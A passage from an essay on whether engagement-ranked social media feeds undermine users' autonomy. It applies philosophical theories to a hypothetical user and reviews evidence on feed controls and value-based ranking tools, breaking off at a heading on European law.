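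By this standard, Ruth's concern for rivers is her own, even though a feed started it, because she is happy to care about them. But if she watches quarrels every night and wishes she didn't, watching them isn't autonomous. The same feed can therefore show her some posts that help her live as she wants and others that get in her way.

Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2025) argues that feeds frustrate these second-order desires by design, because behaviour reveals little about them. Brown also cites an experiment in which economists let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Of the participants, 78 per cent set limits without being paid to and kept them until the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently don't approve of all the time they spend on their phones, though the experiment can't show how much of that time is due to ranking.

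Feeds can also help people find out what they want. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations gave House a reason to question her sexuality, but she worked out the answer herself.

Brown contrasts her with an invented user called Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But if the system chose those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, she is trying to overcome a side of herself that doesn't exist. She approves of her decision, so Frankfurt's test would not detect the mistake.

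A more serious problem for Frankfurt is that whatever shaped a person's desires may also have shaped her opinion of them. In Thomas Hill's well-known example, a "deferential wife" was brought up to put her husband's wishes first and to be content with doing so. Her approval comes from the same upbringing, so it is weak evidence that she is living by her own aims. Likewise, if eight months of videos shaped both Ruth's concern for rivers and her pride in it, her pride is weak evidence that the concern is her own.

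### How did she come to care?

Gerald Dworkin responded by adding a second requirement, which he called procedural independence. People must identify with their desires, and they must have come to do so without manipulation or similar interference.

In 1991, John Christman developed the historical side of this idea by asking whether the person would have resisted developing the desire if she had paid attention as it formed. She must be able to reflect on this without deceiving herself and without any influence that prevents reflection.

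To apply Christman's test, we would have to tell Ruth how X chose the videos. Its model predicted that she would linger and reply because people with similar histories had, and it used no information about sewage. She might say that she doesn't mind, because she has discovered most of the things she loves by accident. Her concern would then pass the test. But she might also learn that the videos had mostly reached her late at night, when she was lonely and easily angered, and that she had hardly ever seen a post questioning the campaign's claims. If she would have resisted that process, her concern fails the test, even though she still wants clean rivers.

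This test is hard to carry out. Nobody asked Ruth eight months ago, and asking her now means asking the person the feed helped to produce, which again raises the question of which of her changing preferences should count. The test also has to separate histories that defeat autonomy from ordinary influences such as loneliness, which has led people to many good causes. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that theories of this kind struggle to do this without drawing an arbitrary line.

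### Who else is in her life?

Relational accounts of autonomy, many of them by feminist philosophers, start from the observation that people become autonomous with others' help and can lose their autonomy through how others treat them. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy: people need the freedom and opportunity to act, the skills to make choices that fit who they are, and a sense that they are entitled to decide for themselves.

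On such accounts, Ruth's autonomy depends more on her circumstances than on the videos. If she has a sister who argues with her about the campaign and friends who don't care about rivers, she can change her mind without much trouble. If she has drifted away from everyone except the campaign's online group, and the group shames members who express doubts, she is less autonomous, even though her desire and its history might be the same in both cases.

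In *Choosing ‘For You’*, Wenzel (2025) applies relational autonomy to TikTok and argues that the app discourages deliberate choices about what to watch. Wenzel also argues that the app's constant adjustments may weaken people's ability to reflect on how much they watch.

| Further facts about Ruth | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | History (Christman) | Relational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wouldn't mind how X chose the videos, and her friends argue with her | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
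| She would have resisted the process if she had seen it, but still approves of her concern | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on her circumstances |
| She wouldn't mind how X chose the videos, but would lose all her friends if she changed her mind | Autonomous | Autonomous | Less autonomous |

Under all three approaches, Ruth can be autonomous in caring about something that a feed introduced to her. Anyone who thinks the feed has wronged her needs a more specific complaint than that it gave her the idea.

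### Wanting less because the feed offers less

Jon Elster described one such complaint in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, because he has unknowingly stopped wanting what he can't have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately giving up an ambition, and from learning by experience that something isn't worth having. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old desire tends to return when the option becomes available again.

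Ruth's concern for rivers isn't adaptive in this sense, because the feed added an option. But suppose she used to love hearing from old friends. Her feed rarely shows their posts, and after a year or two she decides she was never very interested in them. If a researcher asked whether the feed suited her, she would say yes. Surveys that compare feeds with stated preferences can't detect a mismatch that people have adapted to, so they may make a feed look better the longer someone has used it. This could be one reason YouGov found heavy users more favourable to algorithmic feeds. A better test would put her friends' posts back for a month and see whether her interest returned.

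### Manipulation and its missing manipulator

Many critics say that feeds manipulate people. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition, which contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion. A persuader openly offers a person reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to her. A coercer removes all but one acceptable option, and she knows it. A manipulator influences her decision covertly, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions.

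Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends put the finest martinis in front of you, under this definition they are tempting you, not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Suppose other friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though it does you good, because they think the harm lies in losing authorship of the decision. For the same reason, people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway.

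Their clearest example from social media is a Facebook document that leaked in 2017. It described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", which would let advertisers reach them at those moments. Facebook denied using this information to target adverts. Susser and colleagues say that doing so would plainly have been manipulation.

Ordinary ranking is a less clear case, because Susser and colleagues require the influencer to intend the influence to be hidden. X's users know that software picks their posts, and anyone can now look up the weights. Far fewer people realise that replying to a post in annoyance can bring them more posts like it. Nikita Bier has said that the company knew about this effect, but knowing about it is not the same as intending to hide it.

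Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that looking for an intention is unproductive. The intention could belong to the company, an employee or the algorithm. But philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies control their public statements too carefully for outsiders to infer much from them. Each employee may truthfully deny having intended the result. Whether algorithms can intend anything is even more controversial.

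He illustrates the problem with an invented user, Alice, who feels dissatisfied after scrolling through photos of her friends at parties. An advert for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. In another version, her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment to invite her to the concert. She is in no better state to decide carefully, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he had no idea how she felt.

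Graff discusses a proposal that separates the two cases without mentioning intentions. On this view, an influence is manipulative only if it happens partly because it tends to affect people in that way. The advert appears after the party photos because that sequence has worked on people like Alice, whereas Brandon would have written regardless of the effect. Graff thinks this is an improvement but doubts that outsiders could often establish why a neural network produced a particular feed.

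### Wrong because of the risk

Graff proposes instead that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares it to exposing people to asbestos, which wrongs them even without malice and even if none of them falls ill.

He then sets out two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for good reasons, so a false story or an irrational fear can undermine their autonomy. Their reasons must also fit their wider commitments often enough for their lives to be coherent. For example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. If she feels insecure every evening and her feed offers her another night out, such as a concert, she never learns French. She has a decent reason for going out each time, but she didn't choose the overall pattern.

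In Ruth's case, the first condition depends partly on whether the videos are accurate. The second depends on what she has given up to spend her weekends on the river. If she already cared about her town and had been looking for a way to help, the campaign fits her life well.

Graff thinks engagement ranking is especially risky because software can detect moods that a friend would miss, based on scrolling and cursor movements. It will then use any mood that raises its target metrics, whereas a considerate friend stirs up your emotions only for something important.

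The argument avoids two problems of the manipulation charge, since it doesn't require proof of intent or an identified victim. Its main weakness is that the evidence for feeds is thin compared with the evidence for asbestos. We know asbestos is dangerous because researchers found more disease among people exposed to it, whereas the live experiments on feeds mostly found small effects or none and don't seem to have measured values. Graff says that his examples illustrate the risks and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work. He also concedes that a platform doesn't have to leave people perfectly autonomous, only avoid a high probability of making them substantially less so. On present evidence, his argument makes a better case for requiring companies to test for such effects than for condemning every ranked feed.

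Bonicalzi and colleagues give another explanation of how a platform can wrong people without harming them. They distinguish the abilities that make someone autonomous from the right to be treated as an autonomous person. An experienced user who sees through a misleading advert keeps these abilities, but the company that designed it to trick her still treated her as something to exploit.

They see three ways recommenders can threaten the abilities themselves. Recommenders can manipulate people. They can also sort people into groups and keep feeding them what suits the group, until a casual listener starts to think of herself as a devoted fan of some genre. Finally, they can weaken critical thinking, by spreading falsehoods or by showing people so much of the same thing that they lose the habit of questioning it. But Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against imagining a self that nothing influences.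 They suggest that because people often misjudge their own tastes, a recommender's model of those tastes may sometimes be more accurate.

### When the score replaces the value

Platforms also influence people with numbers that everyone can see. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a process that starts with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own lives. For example, a person joins Twitter to have fun and meet people but comes to care more about likes, retweets and followers. Nguyen also describes a couple on a long European holiday with friends who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits.

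Suppose Ruth starts posting about the river because she wants cleaner water, and she wants to treat people decently while campaigning for it. Likes help her see which posts people notice. A year later she would describe her values in the same words, but she chooses what to post by how many likes it will get, and she counts an insult to the water company's staff as a success if it does well. Nguyen calls this application capture. Following the like count has changed how she applies her values but not how she would state them. Schwartz's questionnaire could easily miss this change, since she would still say that a person who cares about nature and other people is very much like her.

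She could also use likes without being captured. If she regularly checked whether popular posts were helping the river, and ignored the like count when they weren't, she would still be acting on her own values.

Value capture can happen in the open and with a person's consent, so it needn't involve manipulation. Nguyen thinks it is harmful because values work best when people adjust them in light of experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. He was happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. Nobody can adjust a like count in that way. X's software counts a like from someone who joined a clean-up the same as a like from someone who enjoyed the insult. Nguyen argues that this crudeness is unavoidable, because a measure that millions of people share has to leave out whatever depends on context.

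C. Thi Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy. Some people buy Fitbits to be captured, because caring about their step count gets them off the sofa. A captured person can also be wholehearted about the new goal, and would then pass Frankfurt's test for autonomy. The study of outrage on Twitter by Brady and colleagues is consistent with likes changing what people post, but it can't show whether likes capture people's values.

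### Power over attention

Even if a feed doesn't change someone's values, the company behind it can have power over her. People can only look at so much, so whoever decides what they see first influences what they think about. Brown describes this as a new social power, drawing on work by Taina Bucher, Ugur Aytac and Seth Lazar.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom helps to explain why someone might object to such power even when its holder does no harm with it. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. In his view, people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. X's control over Ruth is far milder than a master's, but it is hard for her to limit. X has changed its weights repeatedly. Even if every change improved her feed, she had no say in any of them, and the next one could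 make it worse.

Power over attention also affects people who want to be seen. A campaigner whose posts X ranks low loses her audience, whether or not the readers she never reached would have changed their minds. So this power matters even though switching on X's ranking moved political attitudes only slightly and people can ignore what they see. Publishing the weights lets people see how X uses this power but gives them no way to challenge it.

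### Are parents, schools and newspapers any different?

Parents influence their children long before the children can judge what they are taught. If outside influence alone destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous, so critics of feeds need to explain what makes a feed's influence different.

Susser and colleagues reply that online manipulators target particular people using detailed information about their weaknesses, and that it is usually easy to identify who benefits. Nguyen's reply concerns what happens after someone has been influenced. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did. Good parents and teachers likewise give people a starting point and expect them to adapt it.

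These replies are convincing about adverts aimed at insecure teenagers and about like counts, but less so about an ordinary ranked post. Most parents know their children's weaknesses better than X does, and Ruth is as free to develop her own view of rivers as Nguyen was with jazz. Newspapers also choose stories to make money. Feeds differ more clearly from newspapers in that Ruth's neighbours can read the same front page as she does and argue with her about its slant, but they can't see her feed.

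Defenders of recommenders can also argue that these systems increase autonomy. A person needs a decent range of options to live by her own aims, and Ruth didn't know that the river campaign existed. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that recommenders can widen people's interests and save them from sorting through thousands of irrelevant choices. This objection is stronger than the comparison with parents because, if it is right, there is no damage to excuse. But Bonicalzi and colleagues also point out that recommenders tend to favour what is already popular and to keep showing people similar things. X searches for posts close to those a user has reacted to, so Ruth may see a thousand posts about rivers and none about the library that is about to close. The objection is a good defence of recommending things to people, but a defence of ranking by engagement would also have to show that it widens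 people's options more than other kinds of ranking would.

### Leaving, and the lack of a neutral feed

Nobody forces Ruth to use X. If she dislikes its influence, she can leave, and if she stays, she has arguably accepted it.

Nguyen compares this consent to clicking "agree" on a phone's licence agreement. The person consents, but only to the whole package. Ruth can't keep her friends and the river campaign while rejecting the weight on replies. The screen-time experiment also suggests that people use their phones more than they would choose to, so staying isn't good evidence that they approve. And leaving wouldn't undo past influence or protect Ruth from the feed's effects on the people around her.

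However, Ruth can quickly switch to the chronological feed instead of leaving X, and keep all the accounts she follows. That considerably weakens the complaint for anyone who knows about the option, though Ruth's chronological feed will still show posts from the accounts X led her to follow.

Even a chronological feed isn't neutral, since it favours people who post often. Every feed has to put something first, so critics can't reasonably demand one that has no influence. Graff's argument doesn't depend on that demand. He compares platforms to a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants. No building is perfectly safe, but the company is still at fault if it ignored a serious danger that it could have avoided. We can likewise ask which feed leaves people better able to act for good reasons and keep to their own plans. The lack of a neutral feed makes it harder to say how much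 influence is too much, and Graff doesn't offer a precise threshold.

### What disagreeing with a feed requires

Suppose X promotes posts that present politics as a contest to humiliate opponents, and Ruth still thinks people should be kind to their opponents. Together, the arguments above suggest that she needs three things to keep this view.

She has to encounter alternatives. If she never sees anyone argue kindly and win, she may come to think kindness is naive, as the fox decided the grapes were sour. The alternatives needn't come from X, and a sister or a local newspaper may do as well. People who get most of their news and company from one app depend more on what it shows them.

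**Noticing the influence.** Ruth can't allow for a slant she doesn't know about. Many people probably fail this condition to some extent, since X's users tend to overestimate how well the posts it selects suit them. Ruth would need to know roughly why she sees what she sees, including that her angry replies can bring her more quarrels. A vague suspicion of "the algorithm" isn't enough, because Farah had one and drew the wrong conclusion.

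She also has to be able to act on her own view without giving up too much. Scrolling past a quarrel takes almost no effort. Posting kindly when insults get more attention loses her some readers. She may not mind, but a campaigner or a small business that depends on reach may not be able to do without them. Giving up the app could mean losing touch with her friends. Some sacrifice is acceptable, since people with unpopular opinions have always had to give something up, but it shouldn't be so great that only unusually determined people can live by their values.

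Someone can meet all three conditions and still end up agreeing with the feed. Ruth's concern for rivers is an example if she has read the water company's side, knows why the videos reached her, and could drop the campaign without losing her friends.

### The same pressure on millions of people

A push that hardly matters to one person may matter a great deal when a company applies it to everyone. But it doesn't seem any worse for Ruth herself if strangers are under the same pressure. Susser and colleagues even say targeted manipulation is more worrying than uniform manipulation, because it can exploit each person's particular weaknesses.

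But unlike a uniform influence, many separate influences tend to cancel out. Suppose a million people each have a friend who pushes their opinion in a random direction by 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the X experiment. The average opinion would typically move by about 0.12 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.00012 standard deviations. If a single feed pushes them all the same way, the average moves by the full 0.12. If opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people on one side of the old midpoint would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent. That could decide an election, even though hardly anyone would feel much different.

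Uniform pressure also makes the three conditions harder to meet. Ruth's sister was one of her alternatives, but if the feed has changed her sister too, they may no longer disagree. Ruth is less likely to notice a change in herself when everyone around her has changed in the same way. If her friends come to admire humiliating replies, she loses more by being kind offline as well. Nguyen makes a related argument about shared measures. When millions of people judge their posts by the same like count, they lose some of the variety that comes from people working out values to suit their own lives.

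So the same push is worse when it reaches millions, partly because each of them relies on the others to stay aware of other ways of living. But uniform pressure is easier for researchers to detect than targeted pressure. An audit of a few hundred feeds can reveal that X promotes certain values to almost everyone. If the software targeted a different weakness in each person, the effects might cancel out in the average, and an audit of the same size could miss them.

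## Tests of user controls, value-ranked feeds and legal rights

Ruth can easily scroll past one quarrel, but she has to do it every night, and the software learns little from it. She could live by her values more easily if she could say once what she wanted and rely on the feed to change. Platforms now offer controls that come close to this, researchers have built others that go further, and European law gives users a few related rights.

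### What people can ask for

Meta introduced the current version of Facebook's "Your Algorithm" on 13 October 2026. It shows people the interests Facebook has inferred from their activity in the app and lets them remove or add topics. They can also type a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). If someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, 2026).

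Instagram had the feature first. Meta began testing it in October 2025 and opened it to all U.S. Reels users that December, with sample videos for each topic, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. In June 2026, Meta extended it to Instagram's main feed and Explore page.

On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can address a public post to "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of. The request lasts three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples were seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television series the user hasn't watched yet. Three days is long enough for requests like these, but not for someone who wants a permanently kinder feed.

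TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. It says openly that the topic settings don't remove a subject altogether, as Trattner (2026) notes in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

Most of these controls work by topic, but Ruth objects to people humiliating each other, not to politics as a topic. She can explain that in a written request but not by choosing from a list of interests, and Meta says its language models take account of the intent behind a request. But the request will change her feed only if the software can also tell a cruel post about immigration from a civil one.

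### When a request conflicts with a habit

According to Trattner, Meta combines users' written instructions with the signals it already uses. If a user asks for fewer arguments but keeps reading them, the software has to give some weight to both the request and the behavior.

Suppose Facebook scored posts as X does and, as in the earlier example, gave the neighbour's post about the flood 0.10 and the commentator's post mocking refugees 0.26. Ruth asks for fewer political quarrels. Her request takes 0.20 off the commentator's score, a deduction that halves every week. In the first week his post scores 0.06 and ranks below the neighbour's. In the second week it scores 0.16 and ranks first again, although Ruth hasn't changed her mind. If she had replied angrily to a quarrel in the meantime, his lead would be larger.

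The figures are invented, but Meta has used temporary adjustments before. When it introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons (now "Interested" and "Not interested") in 2022, it said they would "temporarily" change a post's ranking score, according to Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. The new Facebook control gives extra weight to interests that users add, but only for a limited period, as Hutchinson reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026).

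One reason to let a request fade is that people's interests pass, and most people never return to a settings page to cancel an old instruction. Meta (2022) also said it had far less data from the buttons than from likes and other interactions. But fading suits passing interests better than values, which by definition last.

### Do the buttons work?

The best-known audit of such controls is a 2022 study of YouTube by the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?* Its 22,722 participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as a dislike, which the researchers assigned at random. For a control group, the button sent nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

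| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control let through more than half of what people had tried to block. The control whose name best matches what Ruth wants to say had almost no effect.

In a later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick found YouTube's controls much more effective. They used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic until the topic took up more of the home page, then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside each video.

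YouTube may have improved the button between the two studies, which also measured different things, similar videos in one and a whole topic in the other. The results probably also differ because the automated accounts had no habits that contradicted their requests. Mozilla's participants were real people, and some of them probably kept watching the kind of video they had rejected. If that explains much of the difference, the buttons work well for the people who need them least, those whose behaviour already matches their instructions.

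Facebook's new control is less than two months old, and nobody seems to have published an independent audit of it. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter informally tested the Instagram version and found that it responded quickly. After the reporter added "snowboarding", the first clip in Reels carried that label, though it showed freestyle skiing. The reporter also tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of and got an error message. A trial like this can show that the control does something, but not whether the effect lasts a month.

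### Should a rejected interest stay rejected?

Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, thinks the lasting effect is what matters. He describes someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

Trattner distinguishes between training a profile through behaviour and deliberately correcting it. He argues that an instruction such as "I no longer want recommendations about this" should have a defined effect, rather than count as one more signal that later clicks can outweigh. Instagram's existing reset button doesn't meet this need because it clears everything and the software then starts learning from behaviour again, which may rebuild the interest the person wanted to lose.

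He demands that platforms keep a pause or removal in place for as long as they said they would, unless the user changes it. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest, and he wants platforms to explain what will replace the removed content, since a feed without disaster videos still needs some rule for choosing posts. He would let platforms adapt their response to vaguer requests, such as "show less", to the user's behaviour, provided they say so.

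People change, so a permanent rejection could trap Ruth in a preference she has outgrown, much as judging a feed by someone's initial preferences can. Trattner's rule mostly avoids this because Ruth can lift the ban whenever she likes, though she won't come across a reason to do so in her feed. Classification errors are a more practical problem. If software can file skiing under snowboarding, it can file a campaign for cleaner rivers under "political quarrels", and a strict ban would then hide posts Ruth wants. To address this, Trattner says the platform should show Ruth how it understood her request and let her correct it.

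His proposal would also let auditors test whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline. He doesn't claim that better controls would cure polarisation or improve anyone's mental health.

### Ranking a feed by Schwartz's values

Users still can't express a preference for kindness by blocking a topic. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that lets people rank posts by the values they express, using Schwartz's list of 19 values.

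First, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the posts. They gave it the definitions of all 19 values, two examples they had labelled by hand, and each post's text, images and links. It scored each value from 0 (absent, or contradicted by the post) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers then compared its labels with those of human readers on 4,562 posts. On average, the model was 0.95 points away from the readers' consensus, while an individual reader was 1.07 points away from the consensus of the others. The model did slightly worse than individual readers on stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

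Next, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the sum of its labels multiplied by those weights:

score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

This has the same form as X's ranking score, but it uses values instead of predicted actions and the user's weights instead of the company's. Suppose Ruth gives caring a weight of 1, tolerance 0.5 and power over people −1, and leaves the other weights at zero.

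| Post | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour thanks people who helped after a flood | Caring 5, dependability 4 | 5 |
| An angry defence of refugees | Concern for all people 6, tolerance 4, power over people 1 | 1 |
| A friend's holiday photos | Hedonism 4 | 0 |
| A commentator mocks refugees | Power over people 4, societal security 3 | −4 |

The order no longer depends on whether Ruth will reply. But the holiday photos, which she always likes, fall below an angry post because they express none of the values she gave weight to. Posts with the same score keep the order X gave them.

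The formula also gives a post that mocks caring a 0 for caring, the same as a recipe, so Ruth can't push the post down by raising the weight on caring. She has to find a value that the post does express, such as power, and give that a negative weight.

### Can people recognise the result?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments on Americans' own For You feeds from X to test whether the sliders made a noticeable difference. They would not if the software mislabeled posts or people misunderstood the values.

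In the first, run in March 2025, 141 people filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. For each trial, a browser extension collected roughly 270 posts from each person's feed. Participants saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts side by side. One followed X's order, and the other ranked posts by how strongly they expressed one of the person's top values. The researchers asked which list contained more of that value. Participants picked the right list in 76.1 per cent of trials, and 36.8 per cent of participants were right in all four trials. If everyone had guessed, about 6 per cent would have got all four right.

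People recognised some values much more easily than others. They identified the list ranked by caring 89.7 per cent of the time and the one ranked by concern for all people 89.1 per cent of the time. They identified the list ranked by independent action 62.0 per cent of the time and the one ranked by avoiding upsetting others 47.1 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. That last value may be harder to recognise than caring because posts that avoid upsetting people need not have any distinctive feature.

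The second experiment, in July 2025, gave 250 people a slider for each of 19 values. Depending on their group, they could move one to five of the sliders or all 19. They adjusted the feed until it suited them, then tried four times to tell a feed ranked by their settings from X's own feed.

| Sliders the participant moved | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One | 72.6% |
| More than one | 61.5% |
| All participants | 63.4% |

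Moving more than two or three sliders didn't make the task significantly harder. People with more sliders didn't find the controls significantly more work either, though some complained that there were too many options and others that they had to leave out values they cared about.

These scores overstate how often people saw the difference, because a guess is right half the time. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't see the difference, they saw it in about 52 per cent of trials in the first experiment, and in only about 23 per cent when they had moved several sliders. So the system does adjust the feed to people's wishes, but someone who sets several sliders will often be unable to tell whether it has.

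People's slider settings were moderately related to their values. Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between slider weights and questionnaire scores was 0.39. People may use a feed to get a break from what matters most to them, or may want to see values they don't share. If a platform copied Ruth's questionnaire answers into her ranking, the result would therefore differ considerably from the ranking she would choose.

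The resulting feeds ordered posts very differently from X's. The researchers compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of posts that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from a shuffled feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. That is a fair conclusion about the order of posts. But X had already selected every post in the experiment, so its selection included some of what these people wanted, and the sliders couldn't add anything it had left out.

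The re-ranking raised posts about other people's welfare the most, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that X's own ranking does roughly the reverse. Yet all 19 values became more prominent on average, even those that few people chose, because posts that express any value tend to rise above posts that express none. A feed ranked this way is more earnest, which Ruth might find tiring.

The researchers asked people whether they could recognise a value-ranked feed but didn't test whether they would choose to read one for a month, which is the main gap in the evidence. Each person used the system in a single session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study is needed, partly because X's own model would learn from what people did with the new feed.

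### More values, and written intentions

Schwartz's list leaves out things people want from a feed, such as humour, so Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) combined six existing lists in *Alexandria*, some from psychology and others written for social media. They began with 145 values and dropped those that software can't detect in a single post, which left 111. They then merged values that usually appeared together in real posts, which left 78. Their browser extension re-ranks a person's X feed live according to the values that person selects from the 78.

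A language model labels each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present. In a check on 12 of the values, its labels matched those of human readers 81.2 per cent of the time on whether a value was present at all.

The team interviewed 12 people who had used the extension and ran an experiment with another 257, giving some the full library and others a single list. People with the full library could express more precisely what they wanted. The interviewees also said the extension had made them more aware of the values in their feeds, which is useful for anyone who overestimates how well a feed suits them. But unlike Schwartz's circle, the library doesn't record which values conflict, so users get no warning when they ask for two that do.

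The values that Kolluri and colleagues dropped included "Diversity of Content" and "Control over your recommender", which they left out because neither is a property of a single post. Any system that scores posts one at a time, such as X's, has the same limit.

Written instructions are more flexible. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a tool from Princeton that builds a new feed from what a person says they want. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds, and works in four stages:

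1. The user describes the feed in ordinary language, and a language model suggests sources and rules for what to include or leave out.
2. The software collects posts from accounts, lists, hashtags, searches and other feeds.
3. A language model scores each post against the user's description.
4. The software orders the posts by the balance the user has chosen between relevance, newness and popularity.

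The user can inspect and edit every stage. The second stage improves most on the sliders, because the posts needn't come from a feed that an engagement model has already filtered. If Ruth asks for news about local services, the tool can find posts about the library that is about to close.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new things to read, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, and felt more in control. Using Bonsai also took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed building a feed, others found it a strain, and several comments favoured a mixture of intentional and engagement-based feeds. A study of fifteen volunteers on a network that attracts people who like to choose their own feeds doesn't show how Facebook's users would react.

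### Living among one's own values

The most serious objection to value-ranked feeds is that showing Ruth only what she values could leave her knowing less about everyone else. Milli and colleagues saw a hint of this on Twitter, where ranking by what people said they wanted mostly removed their opponents' posts. Ruth needs to encounter alternatives if her values are to remain her own, but with such a feed she would be shutting them out herself.

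The slider data modestly support Schwartz's circular arrangement of values. People tended to raise values that sit close together on the circle and lower the ones opposite them, though the pattern was weak (an average correlation of −0.15).

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest two remedies. One is to limit how far anyone can turn a value up or down. For example, if 90 per cent of users see at least two posts about tradition in every hundred, the software could prevent Ruth's feed from going below two. The other is to add "bridging" posts, which express values she doesn't favour but are appreciated by people of many outlooks.

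They haven't tested either remedy, and both return some control to whoever sets the limit. They acknowledge that a company or government could use the same tools to promote its own values to everybody. Researchers chose what to promote in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and the results suggest that an outsider's choice can reduce hostility a little, but Ruth wanted to choose for herself.

Values are broader than opinions, which is somewhat reassuring. A feed ranked by caring could include a conservative neighbour's post about nursing her mother, which a feed ranked by agreement might leave out. How often this would happen depends on whether the language model detects caring in posts by people on both sides. Ruth's present feed isn't a fair sample of human values either, because it has a slant she didn't choose. She would at least know about the slant in a feed ranked by caring.

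### Who will use the controls, and who learns from them?

Most people leave settings alone. Before the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, most had not switched to the chronological feed, although it was one tap away. In the survey that Liu, Wu and Resnick ran alongside their YouTube audit, 44 per cent of 300 American adults didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. A control that only keen users find does little for other users and may make a platform look more responsive than it is.

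The screen-time experiment suggests that some people leave controls unused because they don't know about them or find them too much effort, not because they are content. Designers are therefore trying to make controls easier to use. El Malki and colleagues let novices use ordinary language instead of writing rules. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a button for saying that a post "aligns with my values", and also mention that a platform could learn the weights from past behaviour. That would take users no effort, but the platform would again be inferring Ruth's values from her angry replies. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

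Users reveal more about themselves when a control lets them express more. If Ruth types that she gets lonely at night and wants gentler posts, she tells the company something it could only guess before. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* warns that some people may see the feature as "a data grab", and says it could give marketers deeper insight. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise adverts as well as posts. This makes the worry about a data grab reasonable, though it doesn't show how Meta treats requests typed into "Your Algorithm".

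Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that when people set their values themselves, nobody needs to monitor them continuously to infer those values. This is a good answer for a tool like theirs that works outside the platform. Ruth's weights could stay on her own computer, because the score is calculated from only the weights and each post's labels. Someone still has to label the posts, though, and if a company does it, that company can see what is in her feed. The reply would be much weaker if Facebook ran the sliders, because Meta would then hold both her stated values and the record of her behaviour, including every time her behaviour conflicted with her stated values.

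### What European law gives a user
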